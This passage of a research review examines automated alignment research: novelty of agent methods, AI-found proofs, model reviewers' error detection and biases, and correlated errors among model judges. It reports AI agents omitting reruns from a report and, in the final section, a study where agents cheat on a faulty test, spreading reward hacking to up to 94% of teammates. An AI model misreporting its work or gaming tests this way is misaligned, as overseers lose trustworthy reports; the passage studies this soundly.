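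In Anthropic's August 2026 study, most of the agents' methods came from known families. The 98% figure for sycophancy was similar to the one for power seeking, where 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. To defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the agents combined extra safety training with a published way of editing the model's tendency to refuse. Chen and colleagues attribute these choices to the dominant literature.

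A method from a known family can still be new. An agent may have built the training data in a new way, or found that a familiar objective works on a failure nobody had tried it on. The study classified whole methods by family, which is a coarser check than comparing each claim with its closest source. OpenNovelty's check would also be incomplete, because it leaves out purely experimental results. In an alignment paper, a result such as "this method reduces deception" may be the most important claim to search for.

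The study's records are a good starting point for such a search. Before the experiments, four "librarian" agents surveyed earlier methods. Each agent also had to cite at least five references when describing its method. But if the librarians missed a paper, every agent and any checker who relies on the survey may miss it too. Alignment researchers also publish much of their work as blog posts, which an academic database may not include.

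Chen and colleagues also tried to make the methods more novel. They ran two more agents that could only use a method if a language model rated it sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41. Filtering by a score will raise that score, whether the agent finds newer ideas or just describes existing ones in less familiar terms.

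The methods that passed the filter did at least as well as the others on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. In the behavioural audits, the new method was much better against power seeking but worse against sycophancy. With only two failures, we can't tell whether the filter helps on average. It may still be worth using to make agents explore more widely, as long as nobody treats the novelty score as evidence that a method works.

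Some evidence suggests that the agents needed the older work. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the safety gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. That was a single run, so the difference could be luck. An old method that reduces sycophancy is just as useful as a new one, and the earlier paper may report where the method fails. Novelty matters more for judging how much original research the agents can do.

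### What a proof checker leaves open

In mathematics, a program can confirm that a proof is valid, but a valid proof may still repeat an old one. This has happened repeatedly with problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom's website lists more than 1,000 of them and marks each as open or solved. The label "open" is unreliable because the problems and their solutions are scattered across decades of publications. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site had marked as open.

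*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a project that screened 700 problems labeled "open" with AI, had experts evaluate the results, and classified 13 of the problems as addressed. AI produced seemingly new solutions to five of these, and the team found earlier solutions to the other eight in the literature.

The survey also counts the entries in a public record of AI work on these problems, with data up to the end of June 2026. The record lists 86 results that AI produced with little human help and with no comparable earlier work known at the time. People later found comparable literature for 25 of them (29%). The other 61 are new as far as anyone knows, but earlier solutions to some of them may still turn up.

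An AI system called Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 728 with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A forum member known as KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was said to have solved, then searched for one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports this and adds that an earlier solution may still exist. KoishiChan's record makes the search stronger evidence of novelty, because it suggests that KoishiChan usually finds earlier solutions when they exist.

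A solution can also be new without containing a new idea. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which Bloom co-wrote, many of the problems that AI solved were obscure, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. It names three exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a finite set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Checking novelty therefore requires separate searches for earlier solutions to the problem and earlier uses of the technique.

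Credit was a problem even for a much more important proof. OpenAI gave a committee of five physicists and mathematicians a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. The committee, which David Gross chairs, withheld the proof while reviewing its correctness and attribution. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". The theorem can be new even though its proof depends on other people's ideas, and a proof checker can't identify whose ideas they were.

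The committee also found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. A novelty search therefore has to compare earlier work with what the proof establishes, which may differ from the announced result.

Douglas and colleagues think a group like theirs should hold such material for a short, fixed period, so that it can be released with an account of what it does and does not establish. They think the wider physics community should set that policy. Until it does, they have decided not to delay releases, and they published OpenAI's remaining material with each item marked as unassessed.

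## Do model reviewers repeat the failures of human reviewers?

A model reviewer is a language model that judges a paper, its code or its research record. It can review thousands of papers a day, so it is an obvious way to keep up with automated researchers. Model reviewers do repeat some human failures. Their scores for the same paper vary, and they often miss errors that a reader can't see in the text alone, such as a misquoted source or a missing disclosure. Other failures are specific to models, including very generous scores and a possible preference for AI-written papers. But the best current models find most planted errors, whereas reviewers for the *BMJ* found about a third.

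### Does the same paper get the same score twice?

Human committees at NeurIPS disagreed on about a quarter of the papers they both reviewed. *APRES* (2026) ran a similar experiment with committees of language models and found that they can be significantly more consistent than human ones.

Individual scores are less steady. *Review Arcade* (2026) had four open-weight models review the same papers three times with the same prompt. For 40.5% of papers, at least one of the three scores differed from the others, and for 22.1% the spread was more than half a point. These differences mostly cancel out over a large set of papers, so the average distance between model and human scores barely changed from run to run. A test that reports only averages can therefore make a model look stable even when many of its individual scores vary.

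Changing the prompt had a larger effect, moving that average distance by up to about 0.25 points, and no prompt worked best for every model. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compares a model's scores for differently worded versions of one paper. In its preliminary tests, changing the prompt did not alter the direction or significance of any effect. The two findings are compatible, because a prompt can raise or lower all of a model's scores without changing how two versions compare. A team that scores its agents' reports should use one fixed prompt and compare those scores only with one another.

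Model reviewers can also be consistent without judging quality. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had three models score 50 submissions to ICLR 2026. One of them, Llama 4 Scout, gave accepted papers an average of 8.00 and rejected papers 8.03, with little variation in either group. Two committees of such reviewers would agree almost all the time, but their scores would not distinguish good papers from bad ones.

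### How FLAWS and SPOT test error detection

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserted errors into papers from ICML 2025, another large machine learning conference. A language model listed a paper's main claims. For each claim, it then rewrote one or more passages to introduce an error that undermined the claim while keeping the text coherent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 produced 13,179 such errors in 623 papers.

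Xi and colleagues discarded most of the errors that models had inserted. They gave each altered paper to a fresh copy of the model that had inserted the error, told it that an error had broken one of the paper's claims, and asked it to find the passage. If it succeeded, they dropped the error as too easy. This and other filters left 32% of Gemini's errors and 5% of GPT 5's. The final benchmark has 713 altered papers with one error each. People checked a sample of 118 inserted errors and judged 110 to be valid.

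Each model could list up to ten suspicious passages, most serious first. GPT 5 did best, listing the error in 39.1% of papers and ranking it in its top three in 19.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the error in 21.5% of papers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 19.8%. These figures probably understate how often the models would catch ordinary mistakes, because the filter kept only errors that a leading model had missed.

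Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected real errors instead. Their benchmark, SPOT, draws on withdrawn papers and on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published work. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and human annotators could see it in the paper. That left 91 errors, ranging from invalid proofs to duplicated images, in 83 papers from ten fields. All of these errors had led to a correction or retraction.

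OpenAI's o3 did best on SPOT, finding 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a confirmed error, so a person would have had to read about 16 of them to find one match. Four runs together found 37.8% of the errors, about twice as many as a single run, because each run missed errors that another caught.

### What current models find

Newer models do much better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single pass. Google's tool, PAT, found 89.7%. It uses the same model but splits the paper into segments, spends more computation on the harder ones and merges the results.

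These numbers overstate the improvement since 2025. Jayaram and colleagues list 21.1% as the earlier best result, but that was o3's rate on all 91 errors, including duplicated figures, none of which it found. On equation and proof errors alone, o3 had already found 62.6% within four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. SPOT's papers date from 2024 onwards, so newer models' training data may include some of the retraction notices.

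Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, avoided that last problem by using papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general matters such as a method that doesn't match the results. They ranged from subtle (a wrong sign on a minor term) to blatant (percentages that add up to more than 100). They tested each model with two prompts: a single sentence asking for a referee report, and 978 lines of checking instructions.

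| Share of planted errors found | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 11% or 12% of the errors when prompted for a referee report, but 55.2% of the proof errors when Jayaram and colleagues asked it for an error report. The two sets of errors differ, but much of the gap is probably due to the task. A model that has to summarise a paper, weigh its importance and comment on the writing does less checking. People may have the same weakness, since Xi and colleagues cite evidence that human reviewers assess each criterion less well when they judge several at once.

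This also complicates the comparison with the *BMJ* trials. Those reviewers wrote ordinary reviews, so it is fairer to compare them with models given the one-sentence prompt. With that prompt, GPT-5.5 still found about twice the share of errors that the *BMJ* reviewers found, and Gemini found less than half the share they found. The papers and errors also differed, and none of these benchmarks gave its altered papers to human reviewers.

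### Errors that models and people both miss

The *BMJ* reviewers were bad at finding errors about a study's context, and models have a similar weakness. On the astrophysics papers, no system that relied on a single model call found more than 22.2% of the citation errors, such as reversing a cited paper's conclusion. Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewer, Skepthical, found 46.7% because it has to download and read the cited papers. The coding agent Claude Code found 26.7%. It could also have downloaded the cited papers, and its detailed instructions included checking citations, but it never downloaded any. On the machine learning papers, reading the sources gave no such advantage, possibly because the models already knew that literature.

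Model reviewers are even worse at catching omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by altering text and partly by deleting it. GPT-5.5 caught the most, at 71. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. One deletion removed the statements about pre-registration and about reporting all measures, manipulations and exclusions, and no system's review raised the possibility that the researchers had tried other measures and left them out.

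That is a serious gap for anyone checking automated researchers. In Epoch AI's test, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its report. A reviewer who reads only such a report has to think to ask how many runs there were.

Running the same model again may not help much. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times each, and the extra runs found no further errors. That differs from o3's results on SPOT, possibly because newer models are more consistent or because the errors in Litvak's test were either easy or very hard for these models.

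### False alarms and misplaced criticism

Litvak did not measure false alarms, but GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors. Some of the other comments were presumably right, since the original papers had problems of their own.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured how often the systems' criticisms were false by having each system review unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the criticisms were clearly false, but the share of papers that receive a false criticism can be higher. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 made 69 criticisms of the 15 machine learning papers, and nine of them (13%) were false. If those nine fell on different papers, 60% of the papers received a false criticism. Someone also has to decide which criticisms matter, because GPT-5.5 averaged more than four per paper and a team that rejected every criticised result would reject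 nearly everything.

Criticisms of mathematics need the most checking. Across the leading systems, 30% of these criticisms were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general criticisms.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of model and human reviewers in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, judging whether each criticism was correct, important and supported with evidence. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The models made more incorrect criticisms than that human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

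Kim and colleagues gave the models an advantage by limiting them to five criticisms per paper. The human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms, and one had 72, so they probably included more minor points. According to the scientists' comments, the models had 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers did not share. Three accounted for most of the models' incorrect criticisms: poor knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across long papers and supplementary files, and treating minor issues as serious.

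### Generous scores

Model reviewers can criticize small details and still give high scores. In Fichtl and colleagues' test, human reviewers gave the 50 ICLR submissions an average of 4.3 out of 10. GPT-5 gave them 6.8, and the two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3, both gave 7.9. Since the conference rejected 29 of the 50 papers, a team that relied on these scores would accept a lot of weak work.

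A team could still use GPT-5's scores to rank papers, though not to decide how many are good enough. The scores correlated at 0.62 with the average human score, and accepted papers scored 0.87 points higher than rejected ones. The gap in human reviewers' scores was 1.53 points, but that comparison favours them because the conference used their scores to make its decisions. The two open models' scores had no significant correlation with the human ones.

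Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, found a similar problem in a larger sample of 1,441 papers. They told GPT-5-mini to examine weaknesses as carefully as strengths, and gave it example papers for each score. The model still overrated papers that human reviewers had scored low, while its scores for highly rated papers were closer to the human scores. Part of this may be a statistical effect, because some papers get low scores through bad luck with their reviewers, and even a second group of people would probably rate those papers higher.

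Model reviewers aren't always lenient. In *LLM-REVal*, a study discussed below, GPT-5.5 gave 100 ICLR papers an average score of 5.44, while the conference's own reviewers had given them about 5.41. The two studies used different models, papers and review procedures, so it's unclear which difference removed the leniency. An average can also hide mistakes on individual papers, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that model reviewers have accepted fabricated papers.

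### Do models prefer AI-written papers?

If model reviewers favour writing like their own, they will be too kind to automated researchers. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, tested this with the 100 ICLR papers. For each one, an AI agent wrote a competing paper from the same keywords. Running the experiments would have been too expensive, so the agent predicted the results, and Li and colleagues capped its claimed improvements at those in the matching human paper. In an updated version of the study, three newer models reviewed both sets:

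| Reviewer | Human papers, average score | AI papers, average score | Pairs where the human paper won | Pairs where the AI paper won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 19% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 19% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 29% | 43% |

All three model reviewers scored the AI papers higher than the human papers, by at most a third of a point. Li and colleagues then had two human annotators judge each of the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead, without telling them who had written the papers. The annotators chose the human paper in 56.7% of their judgements and the AI paper in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

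This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because Li and colleagues chose the 15 pairs where the reviewer's scores most favoured the AI paper. If an unbiased reviewer's scores were partly luck, luck would usually have helped the AI paper or hurt the human one in those pairs, so people judging them would often disagree with the reviewer. A random sample of pairs would be a fairer test. The sample is also small: 17 judgements favoured the human paper and 10 favoured the AI paper. If the annotators had no preference and judged independently, a split at least that uneven would happen about a quarter of the time.

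In the study, models scored the AI papers higher, but we don't know whether people would have preferred the human papers in the other 85 pairs. Liu and colleagues also mention an analysis that adjusts for quality and casts doubt on whether the models have a built-in preference for AI authors.

A second experiment gives better evidence that style affects scores. Li and colleagues had a model rewrite parts of the human papers without changing the reported results. When the model polished 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Clearer writing may deserve a slightly higher score, but it doesn't make a result more likely to be true. Reviewers of automated research should be especially wary of this effect, since an agent can easily polish every report.

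Xi and colleagues cite research indicating that human evaluators also tend to favour style over substance, and another study in which models favoured papers by well-known authors. A team can prevent the bias towards well-known authors by removing names from the papers, but style is harder to remove.

### Lower scores for research on failures

In *LLM-REVal*, Li and colleagues noticed that model reviewers kept giving some human-written papers low scores through repeated rounds of revision. Most of these papers examined failures or risks, such as bias, jailbreaks or the limitations of a model, which makes this the study's most worrying result for alignment. Several of the papers had been accepted at ICLR.

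To separate topic from quality, Li and colleagues paired each paper about failures with one that proposed a new method and had the same score from human reviewers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored the papers about failures 0.475 points lower than the new-method papers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.313 points lower. Since the human scores were equal, the models can't simply have copied a penalty from the human reviewers. Li and colleagues suspect that training models to give positive responses makes them mark down negative subjects, but they did not test this.

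Much alignment research involves looking for failures. If a team ranked its agents' reports with a model reviewer that favors positive results, a report that a safety method doesn't work could rank below an equally good report of a new method that does. Ranking the two kinds of report separately would avoid much of the problem.

### Model reviewers at conferences

At AAAI-26, another major AI conference, all 22,977 papers in the main track's full review phase received one clearly labelled AI review. The system, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), examined each paper in five stages, then criticised and revised its own draft. It could run code and search the web. The reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. They included no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

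The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and senior committee members. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own (by 0.22 points) and put too much emphasis on minor issues (by 0.38). Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught.

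These are opinions, and the respondents were volunteers who knew which reviews came from a model. Authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers, perhaps because an AI review with no score could not count directly against their paper. Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on 783 planted errors. It found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. It was weakest on problems with a paper's significance, finding 44.8%.

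At ICLR 2025, a model gave human reviewers feedback on their reviews instead of writing its own. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which about half of the reviews, more than 20,000, received automated comments on common problems. Only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see the comments, and reviewers could ignore them. Zhu and colleagues report that 27% of reviewers updated their reviews, which became 80 words longer and which evaluators judged more informative. These results don't show whether the comments helped reviewers catch more errors in the papers.

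Many reviewers use models without an official programme. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites this estimate, and Jayaram and colleagues add that such reviews broke the conference's rules. Detector errors could make the true share higher or lower.

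If the estimate is right and these reviews were spread at random, about 61% of papers with four reviews had at least one model-written review. The recent ICLR figures on how often human reviewers agree therefore include some reviews written by models.

### How models can inherit human errors

Past reviews are an attractive source of training data because conferences have published many of them. A model trained on them learns to predict what a reviewer would write about a paper. Suppose 100 papers each contain a serious flaw, and reviewers mentioned the flaw when reviewing 30 of them. For the other 70, the correct answer in the training data is a review that overlooks the flaw.

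A model trained on many reviews can avoid some human failures, because learning from both harsh and generous reviewers moves its judgments towards the average. But it will also learn the mistakes most reviewers share. For example, if reviewers rarely ask how many experiments the researchers left out, the model will learn to omit that question from its reviews.

Zubeldia and colleagues' results are consistent with this but don't prove it. OpenReviewer-8B, a model trained on about 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, found 1.1% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning. It is also small and built on an older model, which may matter more than its training data. Human reviewers in the *BMJ* trials found far more than 2% of the planted errors, so copying them can't fully explain the model's poor performance.

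Developers can pass on the same errors by choosing the model that agrees best with past reviewers, even without training it on reviews. In the example above, a model that flags the same 30 papers as the reviewers agrees with them on all 100. A model that finds every flaw agrees with them on only 30, so the developers would choose the worse model. Xi and colleagues built FLAWS partly because human scores are an unreliable standard. As models write more reviews, agreement with past reviews will increasingly measure agreement between models.

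Published papers may be another source of bias. Lee argues that models learn from a scientific literature in which more than 80% of papers report positive results, so they may have a poor sense of what failed research looks like. Lee proposes giving model reviewers examples of failed studies to see whether they catch more errors, but nobody has yet run that experiment.

Developers can keep models from copying reviewers' omissions by training and testing them on collections of known errors instead, but these collections also have gaps. SPOT contains only mistakes that somebody noticed and the authors admitted, and FLAWS contains only mistakes that a language model inserted. A model could do well on both and still miss a kind of error that neither contains.

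## How much does agreement between several models prove?

A team that doesn't trust one model reviewer can add a second and accept a result only if both approve it. If the two miss different flaws, few flawed results will get past both. But models often miss the same flaws, and then their agreement proves little more than the better reviewer's approval would on its own. In one 2026 test, the votes of nine models from seven developers counted for about as much as two independent votes. Agents that read one another's work can also pass on errors, and even cheating.

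### How often two reviewers miss the same flaw

False agreement happens when two reviewers accept the same false claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows that the rate of false agreement depends on the reviewers' error rates on false claims, p1 and p2, and the correlation between their errors, r. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and positive if the reviewers tend to err on the same claims.

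To derive the formula, score each error as 1 and each correct verdict as 0. A reviewer's scores on false claims then have a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Multiplying the two reviewers' scores gives 1 only when both err, so the average of this product is the false agreement rate. The correlation is that average minus p1p2, divided by both standard deviations. Rearranging gives:

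false agreement = p1p2 + r√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. For error rates of 10% and 5%, the first term is 0.5% and the square root is 6.5%:

| Correlation of errors | Flawed results that both accept | Share of the better reviewer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
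| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 | 5% | 0% |

The last row is the maximum, because the two reviewers can't both be wrong more often than the better one is. Of 1,000 flawed results, the better reviewer alone would accept 50. Requiring both to accept reduces that to 5 if their errors are independent, but only to about 25 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. To judge how much the reviewers' agreement is worth, a team therefore needs to know how correlated their errors are as well as how accurate each one is.

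### Nine judges, about two votes

For larger panels, a useful measure is the effective number of votes, which is how many independent judges would average out errors equally well. If each vote has variance v, the average of m independent votes has variance v/m. When every pair of votes correlates at r, the average of n votes has the larger variance (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

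effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges are equivalent to 5 independent votes when the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.1, and to 2.2 when r is 0.39. As the panel grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/r, so at 0.39 no panel can exceed about 2.6. The earlier estimates that 8 to 17 human reviewers would give reliable average ratings assumed independent errors, so they included no such limit.

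In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority choice of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel of nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

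The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges with the same accuracy. The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. However, a team needs labelled examples to know which member is best.

Some items were ambiguous, so an "error" could be a reasonable minority reading. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Ten human judges were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. That comparison favours people, because a mistake most of them share counts as the correct answer. But forecasting shows a similar contrast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors, compared with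 a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Newer models are more accurate but may be even less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two replies. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.41 independent votes.

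A panel with more effective votes isn't always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, the effective votes rose from 1.88 to 3.83 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate, at 93.3%.

The formula also uses only correlations between pairs, which don't determine how often a whole panel fails together. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of flaw. Three reviewers all miss the first kind, and each also misses one other kind that the other two catch. Each reviewer then misses half of the flaws, and any two both miss a quarter, as if their errors were independent. If the errors of all three were independent, 12.5% of the flaws would get past the whole panel, but here 25% do.

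Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models failed on 5.2% of 330 maths problems, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a vote can't produce the right answer to a problem that every model got wrong.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a study of shared mistakes has to correct for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do this by subtracting the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies:

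similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the chance that both models are right plus the chance that both pick the same wrong option. On questions with four options, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 81.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.46. Two independent models that are each right half the time would agree on only 33.3%, so the same 90% agreement gives a similarity of 0.85. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, instead of just its top answer.

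Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a separate test, models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) corrects for accuracy by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer to 60% of these questions, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate pairs agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for whether they shared a developer.

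Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. Questions that two strong models both get wrong may also have an unusually tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend.

Stronger models make more similar mistakes, but two of them are still less likely to both be wrong than two weaker ones. In Hossain and colleagues' test, a group of small open models erred about 34% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20 between their errors. By the formula, two such models would both err on 16% of items. Two models as good as GPT, Claude and Grok, with an 8% error rate and a correlation of 0.56, would both err on only 4.8%. But the second model would catch 53% of the first one's errors in the weaker pair and 40% in the stronger pair. As models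 improve, agreement between two of them becomes more trustworthy mainly because each model is more accurate, and the second opinion adds less.

### Does it help to mix model families?

An obvious way to get independent reviewers is to use models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, which judged whether claims were true. The team read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true from false claims using the model's internal activations. It used two types of probe:

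| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing model families reliably lowered the correlation but barely changed false agreement. The formula shows why. If two models each accept 21% of false claims, which is close to the average for the first probe, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 10.4% to 8.7%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both models' acceptance rates for false claims to 15% would reduce it to 6.8%.

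Two of the five families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made mixed pairs look worse. Without them, mixing families made no difference with one probe and reduced false agreement by about one point with the other. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a team would do better to measure the pair it plans to use than to simply choose models from different companies.

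The measurement also has to use the right task. In Kohli's panel, Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 62 other tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a group of other models averaged 0.90.

Even models of different designs may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. Some verdicts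 may have counted as errors only because the human raters followed unwritten conventions, which no model could have known.

### Finding shared errors without knowing the answers

Measuring false agreement normally requires claims already known to be true or false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without that knowledge, that models share some errors. They used pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, even if the person checking doesn't know which one it is.

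Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of the 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the check proves six shared errors. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and nobody can tell them from correct answers without knowing which claim is true. The check also misses cases where only one model contradicts itself.

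After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught 30% to 78% of false agreements in their direct answers, depending on the dataset, and 5% to 77% with the probes. It works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, the ones a team would most want as reviewers. Finding no contradictions therefore doesn't rule out shared errors.

Many errors in alignment research would be consistent in this way. If an agent's training data contained the test answers and neither reviewer noticed, both might accept "this gain would hold up on new questions" and reject its negation. Writing suitable pairs also takes care, because "the method reduces deception" and "the method increases deception" can both be true if it does one in short conversations and the other in long ones.

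The models' confidence can help find some of the remaining errors. Gorbett and colleagues examined the tenth of jointly accepted claims on which the probes were least confident and found that 23% were false, compared with 10% in a random sample.

### When agents read one another's work

The correlation between two models' errors also depends on what they have read. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave models questions with enough evidence to answer them, then added another agent's message. Models switched to a wrong answer in 11% of the 2,667 cases where they had answered correctly alone. In 77 of the 82 switches that the team examined, the model had copied the other agent's specific mistake. Letting the model answer before it saw the message did not prevent these switches. Messages also corrected many errors, so cutting off all communication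 would lose those corrections.

Wrong answers from peers may sway a model more than right ones. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small, older models the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 16% of their correct answers when the peers were divided and 63% when the peers were unanimously wrong. They corrected 33% of their wrong answers when the peers were divided and only 52% when the peers were unanimously right. More capable models seem to conform less, but *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that each model conforms most on the tasks that are hardest for it, which is where a reviewer most needs an independent second opinion.

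Cheating can spread in the same way. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests, which left an honest agent to fail the faulty test or report it. In some experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted it. The main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, behaved very differently depending on what it saw:

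| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

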